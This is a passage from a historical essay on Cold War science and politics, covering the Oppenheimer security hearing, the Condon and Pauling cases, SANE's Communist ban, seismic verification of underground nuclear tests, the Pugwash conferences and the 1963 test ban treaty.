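Kinsey is the clearest casualty. The Rockefeller Foundation ended his funding in 1954, while Reece was investigating it, and he died two years later without finding a comparable funder. Reece may not deserve all the blame, since some of the foundation's own officers had long disliked the project and leading statisticians had just criticized how Kinsey chose his interviewees. But the timing suggests that the investigation contributed to the decision.

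The subjects that social scientists avoided are harder to count, because no archive lists the proposals they never sent. The NSF itself kept its distance from race, sex and party politics in the 1950s. Looking scientific did not protect the field permanently. In 1982 the Reagan administration cut the NSF's social science budget from $33 million to $10.1 million. It said it was saving money, but Solovey finds that worries about ideology were behind the cuts.

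In 1964 the Army began to plan Project Camelot, a study of the causes of unrest in Latin America and elsewhere that was meant to help the US prevent revolutions. An American anthropologist invited Chilean scholars to take part without telling them that the Army was paying for it. The scholars found out in 1965, and Chilean newspapers and politicians denounced the project. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara canceled it that July, before the main research had begun.

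Brooks, who thought other military-funded research on foreign countries had been rather good, called Camelot "ill-designed". Chileans had much better grounds for suspicion than Reece ever had, because a foreign government really was paying for Camelot and the man recruiting for it had concealed this. By the end of the decade, fifteen years after Reece had accused the funders of social science of trying to overthrow the existing order, radical critics in the US were attacking social scientists for serving it.

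## Robert Oppenheimer's security hearing, 1954

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the atomic bomb. In June 1954, the government revoked his security clearance. One of the reasons officials gave during the case was that he had advised against an urgent program to build a hydrogen bomb.

### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, then asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super". Oppenheimer chaired this committee of nine scientists and engineers. The bomb would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Its explosion would have no natural upper limit, because deuterium is cheap and a designer could keep adding more.

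The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that an "imaginative and concerted" effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present opposed such an effort, but they disagreed about the conditions for renouncing the weapon.

Six members of the General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", because its main use would be to destroy whole cities. They didn't think an American program would deter the Soviet Union from starting its own. They argued that if the Soviets used such a bomb, the large American stockpile of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

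The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used even stronger language and called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted Washington to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a Soviet test from a distance, which would allow some verification without inspectors. Their proposal was therefore closer to a joint pause than to the unilateral restraint the majority proposed.

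Neither group was pacifist. The same report recommended that the commission study ways to produce more bomb material and work harder on battlefield atomic weapons.

President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. Early designs did not work, but in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that would, and Oppenheimer supported it. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested a comparable one. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, later reviewed the 1949 advice in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged it basically correct. Like the committee's majority, he thought American atomic bombs would have kept the country safe even if the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb first.

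### Borden's letter and the charges

By 1953 Oppenheimer had made powerful enemies. He had annoyed the Air Force by recommending small battlefield weapons and better air defenses when it wanted long-range bombers. He had also humiliated Lewis Strauss at a 1949 congressional hearing by dismissing his fears about exporting radioactive isotopes. Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in the summer of 1953.

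That November William Borden, a former staff director of Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. He also claimed that Oppenheimer had influenced American policy under Soviet orders. He inferred this from old security files and from Oppenheimer's advice. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed part of the letter.

The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of the facts, but it still called Oppenheimer a serious security threat. The online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* reports that Eisenhower's advisers also worried that Joseph McCarthy would find out and accuse the administration of protecting Oppenheimer. In December Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information.

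The Atomic Energy Commission's *Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer* (1953) followed on December 23. Most of it concerned Communists he had known before and during the war, and it didn't repeat Borden's claim that Oppenheimer was a spy. His brother, his wife and a former fiancée had been Communist Party members, and he had reportedly given the party $150 a month until April 1942. Security officers had known most of this when they let him run Los Alamos.

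The charge about Haakon Chevalier was more serious. In late 1942 or early 1943 Chevalier, a professor of French and a close friend, told Oppenheimer that George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he waited about eight months before telling security officers. He then named Eltenton but not Chevalier, and invented a story about three approaches. He named Chevalier only in December 1943, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, ordered him to.

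The letter's last charges were that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, had continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it. It concluded that the opposition he led "has definitely slowed down its development". Disobeying a presidential decision or sabotaging a program would be misconduct, but the commission's general manager also listed an opinion the commission had requested in 1949 among the reasons to question Oppenheimer's "veracity, conduct and even ... loyalty".

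Strauss gave Oppenheimer the chance to resign quietly. In *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him*, Oppenheimer (1954) refused to accept "the suggestion that I am unfit for public service" and asked for a hearing.

### An unfair hearing

The hearing began on April 12, 1954, before a board of three: Gordon Gray, a university president and former Army secretary; Thomas Morgan, a businessman; and Ward Evans, a chemist. It was supposed to be an inquiry, but the commission ran it like a prosecution without giving Oppenheimer the protections of a trial.

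Strauss chose the board members and hired Roger Robb, an aggressive trial lawyer, to present the case. Before the hearing, Robb spent a week going through the secret files with the board, without Oppenheimer's lawyers present. At Strauss's request, the FBI bugged and wiretapped Oppenheimer and his lawyers. According to the historian Priscilla McMillan, an FBI official carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. Robb could therefore prepare for arguments the defense had discussed in private.

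Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no security clearance. He at first decided not to ask for one, which was a mistake. When he changed his mind in late March, the commission said it was too late, although Robb's clearance had taken eight days. The commission refused to give Garrison documents he asked for, then declassified some of them in the middle of cross-examination, when Oppenheimer had no time to study them.

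Oppenheimer had four lawyers and could question every witness, and for those reasons the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) called the proceeding "a just hearing". But the right to question witnesses was little help when their testimony concerned documents he had never seen.

A few days before the hearing began, McCarthy claimed on television that someone had deliberately delayed the hydrogen bomb by 18 months. "Was it loyal Americans?" he asked. "Or was it traitors in our government?" Like Trump in 2026, he gave no names. The next day Eisenhower denied that there had been any delay, which was hard to reconcile with the letter his officials had sent Oppenheimer.

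### Teller, Rabi and Bush

Teller, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb since the war, gave the most damaging testimony of any scientist. He said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but had often found his actions "confused and complicated" and wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more" (Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Teller did not think Oppenheimer would knowingly harm the country. But he said that if the question was Oppenheimer's "wisdom and judgment" since 1945, it would be wiser not to clear him.

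By that standard, the government could revoke the clearance of anyone whose advice it later judged bad. Teller also said the country could have had the bomb about four years earlier if people like Oppenheimer had supported the work from 1945, though he admitted nobody could prove it.

Rabi thought the government didn't need a hearing. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he pointed out that Oppenheimer gave advice only when officials asked for it, so they could stop asking if they no longer wanted it. Oppenheimer had given the country the atomic bomb and a whole series of improved ones, Rabi said, "and what more do you want, mermaids?"

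Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the war, told the board members that they should have refused to hear the charges as written. He said Oppenheimer was "being pilloried because he had strong opinions" (quoted in Ptak 2010).

Conant argued that if sympathy for the Soviet Union lay behind Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb, it should have shown up in his other advice too. But Oppenheimer had pushed for ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests, helped revive Los Alamos after the war and backed sending more American troops to Europe. Conant's method is much better than the one prosecutors used on Owen Lattimore, because it also counts the times the accused disagreed with Moscow. The critic Diana Trilling, a firm anti-Communist, read the whole transcript for *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954) and also found neither pacifism nor "tenderness for the Soviet Union" behind Oppenheimer's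 advice.

Robb did better when he asked about the 1949 report itself. Oppenheimer said he had opposed only a crash program. Robb then read him the majority's sentence that a super bomb "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the program altogether, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Because Oppenheimer was defending the advice under oath, any mistake in his account could be taken as evidence of dishonesty.

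Of the 38 witnesses other than Oppenheimer and his wife, only Borden directly accused him of disloyalty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scientists React to Board Verdict* (1954).

### Two verdicts with different reasons

On May 27 the board found unanimously that Oppenheimer was loyal. It also credited him with "an unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets". Gray and Morgan nevertheless voted against restoring his clearance.

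The board's majority gave four grounds for not reinstating Oppenheimer's clearance: he had disregarded the security system, was too easily influenced, had behaved in a "disturbing" way over the hydrogen bomb, and had not been fully candid with the board. They found that he had not openly opposed the hydrogen bomb project or refused to cooperate after Truman's decision. But they thought the work would have gone faster if he had been enthusiastic, and that "whatever the motivation, the security interests of the United States were affected."

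Gray and Morgan rejected the claim that Oppenheimer was acting for the Soviets, but used the claim that he had slowed the hydrogen bomb as a reason to exclude him. The second claim was weak, because Truman took only three months to decide to pursue the bomb, and scientists had no workable design for the following year. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes Evans's dissent, in which he found "absolutely nothing in the testimony" to show that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb.

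The commission upheld the result on June 29 by four votes to one, about a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. But Strauss and two colleagues did not use Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb as a ground. They wrote that he "was, of course, entitled to his opinion", and that the board had attached no importance to his opinions either, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the board's third ground. The three relied instead on "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and listed six examples of false or misleading statements, beginning with the Chevalier story. One example still concerned the 1949 report, because Oppenheimer had not mentioned a letter in which an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, leaned toward building the bomb.

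Thomas Murray was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal. Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, reached that conclusion by defining loyalty as strict obedience to security rules. Yet he also gave one of the clearest defenses of Oppenheimer's right to oppose the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that a government can demand a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm, and that punishing bad advice would create a "crime of opinion".

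### Whether he was a security risk

The best case for the decision rests on Oppenheimer's conduct in the Chevalier affair, not on his views about the hydrogen bomb. He had lied to officers investigating Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project, which delayed their search for the go-between, his friend Haakon Chevalier. He stayed friends with Chevalier and visited him in Paris in December 1953. A clerk with that record would probably have lost his clearance, and Oppenheimer knew far more than a clerk. The legal test was whether he posed a future danger, which did not require proof of a crime. Even Groves, who praised Oppenheimer's wartime work and would have been "amazed" by any disloyal act, said that under his own reading of the law he would not clear him in 1954.

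Henry Smyth, the only scientist on the commission, opposed revoking Oppenheimer's clearance. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, argued that a security system exists to protect secrets, and that years of surveillance had found none that Oppenheimer had given away. He considered the Chevalier lie inexcusable but noted that it was 11 years old, and he thought the other examples were mostly lapses of memory or minor contradictions.

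The timing supports Smyth. Groves had kept Oppenheimer at Los Alamos after hearing the true story, and the commission knew the main facts when it cleared him in 1947. The biggest changes after that were that Oppenheimer lost several arguments about weapons and Strauss came to power.

No one lost a clearance solely for opposing the hydrogen bomb. Rabi had signed the harsher of the two 1949 statements against it, and he succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee. Rabi had no Communist past and no false story to explain. Oppenheimer's record made him vulnerable, and people used it against him because of his advice.

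Archives opened since the 1990s show, about as conclusively as such evidence can, that Oppenheimer was not a Soviet spy. Soviet intelligence had sources at Los Alamos, notably the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. *Spies* (2009), by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, uses notes from KGB files to show that Soviet officers tried repeatedly to recruit Oppenheimer and failed. It also concludes that he was secretly a Communist until about 1942, which he always denied and some of his biographers still doubt. FBI papers cited in *Brotherhood of the Bomb*'s "Notes for Chapter Seventeen" record a wartime account that involved his brother Frank in the Chevalier affair, so the story he told in 1954 was also incomplete if he had been protecting Frank.

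So Borden was wrong on the main point, but the commission had some reason to doubt Oppenheimer's candor. The Energy Department, which inherited the commission's work, vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, blamed "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". Her order did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance.

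### Edward Condon and the scientists' federation

Scientists protested immediately. At Los Alamos, 282 people signed a petition in one day, and more than half of the scientific staff had soon signed. The council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers would learn to give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid." Many physicists shunned Teller for years. But scientists did not resign en masse from the weapons laboratories, and it is impossible to know how many opinions advisers kept to themselves.

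The protests may have changed the government's reasons more than its decision. Most of them attacked the idea that a scientist owed the government enthusiasm, and a few weeks later the Atomic Energy Commission based its decision against Oppenheimer on his character.

Six years earlier, scientists had saved a colleague, Edward Condon, a physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It objected to his contacts with Soviet and Eastern European diplomats and with people it suspected of spying. It quoted an FBI letter about one such contact but left out the letter's statement that there was no evidence the contact had involved espionage. Condon had also campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, which many of his critics opposed.

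Scientific societies and Nobel laureates defended him in public, the Truman administration stood by him, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that July. He kept his job until 1951, when he left for the glass company Corning. In 1954, however, the Navy suspended a clearance he had just received, and he resigned as Corning's research director.

Defending a colleague could look suspicious. Condon had attacked Oppenheimer in 1949 for testifying against another physicist, Bernard Peters. Oppenheimer still said in 1954 that he would support Condon in Condon's loyalty investigation, and according to Time, the board cited this as a sign that Oppenheimer was too easily influenced.

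The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project had founded after the war, was the obvious group to lead a wider campaign. The historian Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) describes it as cautious. Its leaders helped individual scientists, asked for fairer procedures and preferred to deal with officials in private. They mostly didn't challenge the principle that the government could judge people by their associations, partly because they feared accusations that the Federation itself was a Communist group.

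The Federation was still cautious in 1954, when ten of its officers and advisers wrote an open letter to Eisenhower. They found much "that is commendable" in the commission's security procedures and asked him to clarify what "security risk" meant. This kept the Federation respectable, but a group that accepts that associations matter and asks only for fair hearings has little basis to object when a board holds a hearing and finds that someone's associations were bad.

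### Rabi and Bethe

Other scientists stayed inside the government and kept arguing for restraint. In February 1950, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, joined 11 other physicists in urging the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. He later helped design the bomb. As president of the American Physical Society, he issued its protest over the Oppenheimer case in 1954, but he kept his clearance and his work as a weapons consultant.

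Bethe's work on the bomb made it hard to accuse him of wanting the Soviet Union to win. But he had helped to build a weapon he had hoped would prove impossible, which some opponents of the bomb would have refused to do.

Rabi chaired the General Advisory Committee until 1956 and had known Eisenhower since Eisenhower was president of Columbia University. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Rabi urged him to appoint a full-time science adviser. Rabi and Bethe both served on the new President's Science Advisory Committee, where they argued for a nuclear test ban and had access to the same secrets as its opponents.

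Oppenheimer never advised the government on secret matters again. He ran the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton until 1966. In 1963 President Lyndon Johnson gave him the Atomic Energy Commission's Fermi Award but did not restore his clearance. The case also hurt Strauss's career. When Eisenhower nominated him as secretary of commerce in 1959, scientists testified against him, and the Senate rejected him by 49 votes to 46.

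## Advocates of a nuclear test ban, 1957 to 1963

Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had kept their security clearances when Robert Oppenheimer lost his, argued for a nuclear test ban from inside the government. By 1957, many Americans without clearances also wanted a ban. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in 1954 and killed one of its crew, and parents were now worried about radioactive material in milk.

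Americans who campaigned for a test ban were asking for something Soviet leaders were also publicly calling for. In 1958 Time's *The Atom* complained that opponents of testing were following the wishes of "the sworn enemies of religion, liberty and peace itself".

Advocates responded to this suspicion in different ways. The chemist Linus Pauling refused to cooperate with his accusers. The leaders of the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) expelled Communists. Scientists with government positions tried to work out how small a secret test they could detect.

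### Linus Pauling's petition

In January 1958 Pauling, a Nobel laureate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. 9,235 scientists around the world had signed it, including 37 Nobel laureates.

Linus Pauling argued that fallout would cause cancers and birth defects. The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted testing to continue, replied that cigarettes shortened lives far more. Both men could be right, because a risk too small for any one person to notice can still kill many people if three billion share it. But Pauling sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. Time magazine called the genetic effect of fallout "a wide-open scientific question".

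Congress had suspected Pauling for years. In 1951 the House Un-American Activities Committee wrote that he had "not deviated a hairsbreadth" from loyalty to the Communist cause since 1946. Pauling swore that he was not a Communist. Like Owen Lattimore's prosecutors, the committee judged him by how often he agreed with Moscow. It did not take into account that Soviet chemists had denounced his theory of chemical bonds as contrary to Marxism. Pauling later protested to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, over Soviet tests in 1961.

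In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee summoned Pauling. Under Pat McCarran, the subcommittee had investigated the Institute of Pacific Relations; its acting chairman was now Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat. According to Press' *Inquiry Subpoenas Pauling* (1960), the subject of the inquiry was "Communist participation in, or support of, a propaganda campaign against nuclear testing."

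The subcommittee wanted the names of the people who had helped gather the signatures, but Pauling refused to give them. He said that his conscience would not let him protect himself "by sacrificing the idealistic young people" who had helped him, as *Anti-Test Campaign* reports. He did not invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Doing so would have protected him from prosecution for contempt of Congress, but many people would have taken it as a confession.

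In *The Case of Dr. Pauling*, Dodd called it "preposterous" to suggest that the subcommittee would take reprisals. He argued that a petition is a public act and that its organizers have no right to anonymity. He had some reason to ask who had organized this one, since about four in ten of the signers came from Communist countries, where scientists could hardly have circulated such a petition without official approval. But the Americans who had collected signatures had good reason to fear reprisals after what had happened to John Service and Edward Condon, and their names would not have revealed whether anyone in Moscow was directing Pauling.

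Pauling refused again that October, and the subcommittee let him go. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Linus Carl Pauling* (1960) said his refusal could have led to a contempt citation and jail. Instead, according to Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961), the senators accused him in March 1961 of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and alleged that Communists had exploited the petition. This was much less serious than alleging that he worked for the Communists.

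Because of his campaign, he still lost friends, research money and eventually the job he had held at Caltech for 33 years, according to the Academy of Achievement. He had also lost his passport for a time in an earlier dispute with the State Department.

### SANE and the Abrams affair

SANE was a more conventional organization. Its co-chairman, Norman Cousins, edited the *Saturday Review*, and its early supporters included the theologian Paul Tillich and the pollster Elmo Roper. By mid-1958 it had about 25,000 members and more than 100 chapters, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

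In May 1960 SANE filled Madison Square Garden in New York for a rally that Henry Abrams, a local leader, had done much to organize. Shortly before the rally, Dodd's subcommittee questioned Abrams about Communist ties, and he invoked the Fifth Amendment. Cousins then asked him privately whether he was a Communist. Abrams refused on principle to answer, and Cousins dismissed him. After the rally, Dodd told the Senate that Communists had infiltrated SANE and urged its leaders to purge them.

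Within days SANE's national board adopted a rule barring Communists and followers of other totalitarian doctrines from membership. Pauling withdrew as a sponsor, and Robert Gilmore, a Quaker pacifist, left the board. Several New York chapters resisted. That November the national committee ended the charters of its New York groups and replaced them with new neighborhood committees, according to The Harvard Crimson.

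There was a good case for the rule. Members of the American Communist Party were expected to follow Moscow's line, and in 1939 they had abruptly switched from opposing Hitler to opposing a war against him. Someone under that discipline couldn't honestly join a campaign that might have to condemn Soviet tests. Cousins said SANE barred anyone who was not free to criticize other countries by the standards they applied to the United States, a sensible condition for a group that wanted both superpowers to stop testing. According to EBSCO, SANE's leaders investigated and found that some members did have Communist affiliations.

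Critics such as the pacifist A. J. Muste thought SANE had given in to the methods it ought to have opposed. Nobody showed that Abrams had changed SANE's policy or slipped Soviet arguments into its advertisements. Cousins dismissed him for refusing to answer a question, while a senator was demanding action. SANE could instead have judged members by their conduct, for example by expelling anyone who defended Soviet tests while attacking American ones. Because of the purge, SANE also lost some of its most energetic volunteers in the city where it was strongest.

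It didn't end the accusations, either. In 1961 the subcommittee's chairman, James Eastland, was still linking SANE to Communism, and SANE's political director had to explain that the organization had dealt with the New York groups months earlier. The Harvard historian H. Stuart Hughes, a sponsor of SANE, said the senators wanted to "discredit the whole peace and disarmament movement".

However, Cousins kept his access to the government. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he carried messages between President John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev to help break the deadlock over a test ban. If SANE had defied Dodd, Kennedy might have hesitated to use Cousins. But Cousins was well known before SANE existed, so Kennedy might have chosen him anyway. I think the rule was defensible, but dismissing Abrams under pressure from the Senate was not.

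### How to detect an underground explosion

Early in 1958 President Eisenhower's science adviser appointed a panel under Bethe to study whether the United States could monitor a test ban. Its members came from the President's Science Advisory Committee, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department. The panel reported in April that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions as small as one or two kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The panel also concluded that further testing by both countries would quickly erode the American technical lead. In effect, it argued that a ban would help the United States more than the Soviet Union.

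Teller complained that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating. Secret tests in the air or the sea would be hard to hide because explosions there leave radioactive debris or make loud sound waves. To detect underground tests, monitors had to rely on seismology. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains it in detail.

A buried explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. The push travels through the earth as a P-wave, the fastest kind of seismic wave, which moves much as sound does in air. Instruments at distant stations record when the ground moves and by how much. An analyst can use the arrival times at several stations to work out where the wave started. She can also calculate the magnitude from the wave's strength, after allowing for distance. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground movement.

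She then has to decide whether the source was a bomb or an earthquake. In 1958 the experts accepted only one way to tell them apart, the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outward, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. A clear downward first movement at any station therefore rules out a bomb.

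If the wave is weak, though, the earth's constant background trembling hides its first movement. The analyst then can't tell whether the event was a small earthquake or a small bomb, and someone has to visit the site. Small earthquakes are also much more common than large ones, so trying to detect smaller bombs means investigating many more earthquakes.

### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from the two blocs met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958, to design a monitoring system. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the American delegates would treat the talks as "a purely scientific technical matter" and would need no political guidance. The Soviet Union sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists.

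They had seismic records from only one underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission had announced that stations detected it no more than 250 miles away. After knowledgeable scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to about 2,300 miles, based on a faint signal in Alaska.

The Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations worldwide. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and a few ships. He expected this system to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons. That would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year, depending on the estimate. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan. Eisenhower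 proposed formal negotiations and a one-year halt to American tests starting October 31.

The agreement soon broke down. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada. Records from two of them, of five and 19 kilotons, were good enough to check Penney's system. American seismologists concluded that the system would work reliably only above about 20 kilotons, but Soviet negotiators suspected a trick.

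### Small explosions and the "big hole"

The two sides' experts met again in late 1959 to argue about the new data. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* shows how much depended on the formula for estimating an explosion's seismic magnitude from its yield. For an explosion of *Y* kilotons, the Americans estimated the magnitude as 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviet scientists left out stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers away, where the earth's structure weakens the waves. They also dropped the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes, and arrived at 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

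| Size of explosion | American formula | Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |

The formulas give nearly the same seismic magnitude for a 20-kiloton bomb but differ by half a magnitude unit for a one-kiloton bomb. The American count was 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000.

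The American physicist Albert Latter then presented a theory that worried supporters of a ban even more. An explosion ordinarily crushes the rock around it, which produces a strong seismic wave. Latter calculated that if a bomb exploded in a big enough underground cavity, the pressure on the walls would be too low to crush them. The rock would only flex and spring back, and the seismic signal might be as much as 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton bomb could look like a one-kiloton bomb. Seismologists call this effect decoupling.

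Latter opposed a test ban, but Bethe, who strongly supported one, presented the theory with him. Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned". They attacked the mathematics, then conceded that the theory was valid but doubted that anyone could make it work. Small explosions in cavities later confirmed that decoupling works, though less well than Latter had calculated. In an American nuclear test in 1966, a salt cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. Digging a hole big enough to hide a large bomb would have been a huge project that spies or satellites might have noticed.

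### From trust to measurement

Before 1958, people argued mainly about whether the Soviet Union would keep its word. Teller was still arguing about this when he compared verification to Prohibition and wrote that "the bootlegger has a great advantage". By then seismologists were asking how large a test a cheater could hide and how likely inspectors were to catch it, which were more useful questions. Verifying an AI agreement raises similar ones.

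Governments can bargain over numbers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1960. In February the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons, with roughly 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold but rejected the inspection quota and wanted smaller tests halted as well.

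The argument remained political despite the measurements. Barth found that in 1959 the scientists split by country on nearly every point, including the quality of a standard American seismometer, which no Soviet scientist would defend and no American would criticize. Distrust also affected which measurements people believed. In March 1960 Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground and reported that the waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Latter refused to accept this without more details. Richards and Zavales think the report was about right, because seismic waves travel better through the rock at the Soviet site.

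The threshold the Americans proposed would therefore have been much stricter on the Soviet Union than they realized. At the main Soviet underground test site, magnitude 4.75 corresponded to only 2.5 kilotons. The American estimates of false alarms were also far too high. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was close to zero.

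None of this proves that Romney was dishonest, since he had very little data and seismology was a small field. Eisenhower's advisers responded sensibly by recommending far more money for research. The government then paid for about 125 standardized seismic stations around the world, whose earthquake records later helped geologists confirm that the continents move. Even with perfect records, a president would have had to decide how much undetected cheating to accept.

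### The Pugwash conferences

Western and Soviet scientists also met privately. Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had called for such meetings in 1955, and the first took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a rich American industrialist who had grown friendly with Khrushchev, paid for it.

Eaton was the group's biggest weakness. He accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet government in 1960, and anti-Communists brought it up constantly. The scientists who ran the conferences had already begun raising most of their money elsewhere, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and they declined even his secretarial help for their 1960 meeting in Moscow.

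In 1961 Dodd's subcommittee published a 139-page staff report on the Pugwash conferences. In a chapter of *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), the historian Paul Rubinson writes that Dodd denounced the conferences as "communist conclaves" and portrayed the American participants as unwitting dupes. The subcommittee's staff argued that Soviet scientists arrived as captives of a political dogma and that Western scientists could not compete with them. According to Rubinson, the only evidence was favorable coverage of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*.

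Archives opened since then support part of what Dodd said. Soviet participants needed the Communist Party's approval and had to repeat enough of the Party's official peace policy to keep that approval. The Soviet foreign ministry at first preferred organizations that Communists controlled more openly, but Khrushchev overruled it in favor of Pugwash. So the Soviet government did hope to use the conferences. But the Western scientists knew whom their Soviet colleagues worked for, and the archives don't show that Pugwash led the United States into a bad agreement.

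American participants also made sure to tell their government what they heard. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who sat on Eisenhower's science committee, went to the second conference in 1958 and reported to the committee and the president that a test ban would not endanger the country. After the Moscow meeting, he told the State Department that Soviet leaders seemed willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. The MIT physicist Bernard Feld later routinely sent the department the conference papers, and officials discreetly briefed American participants before they left.

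Officials didn't always welcome this. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's second science adviser, told the organizers in 1960 that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences." But Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser in 1961, and Dodd's report did little harm while Kennedy was president. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his Soviet contacts had been very important to his work for the treaty.

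The Soviet Union's resumption of testing in September 1961 gave skeptics one strong piece of evidence. It ended a pause that both countries had observed for almost three years, and it must have taken months to prepare. In the 1963 hearings, conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists in Moscow of "lying" to Wiesner while their government planned new tests. The scientists may not have known about the plans, but either way, their friendly conversations with him were a poor guide to what the Soviet military would do.

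### The treaty of 1963

In December 1962 Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would allow inspections, but only two or three a year. The United States eventually lowered its demand to seven. Even three inspections would have made a careful cheat hesitate, and a determined one might have risked seven, but neither government would move further.

In the summer of 1963, negotiators for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on a complete ban. In April 1959, Eisenhower had proposed banning only the tests that countries could easily police, and Khrushchev had rejected the idea. The negotiators now took ten days to agree on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they initialed it on July 25.

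Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty mainly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The United States didn't trust its seismometers to detect violations without inspections, and the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies. Leaving out underground tests also made the treaty more acceptable to American generals and weapons designers, who wanted to keep testing. Monitors outside the Soviet Union could detect most tests in the atmosphere, so Secretary of State Dean Rusk could tell senators that the treaty did not rest on trust.

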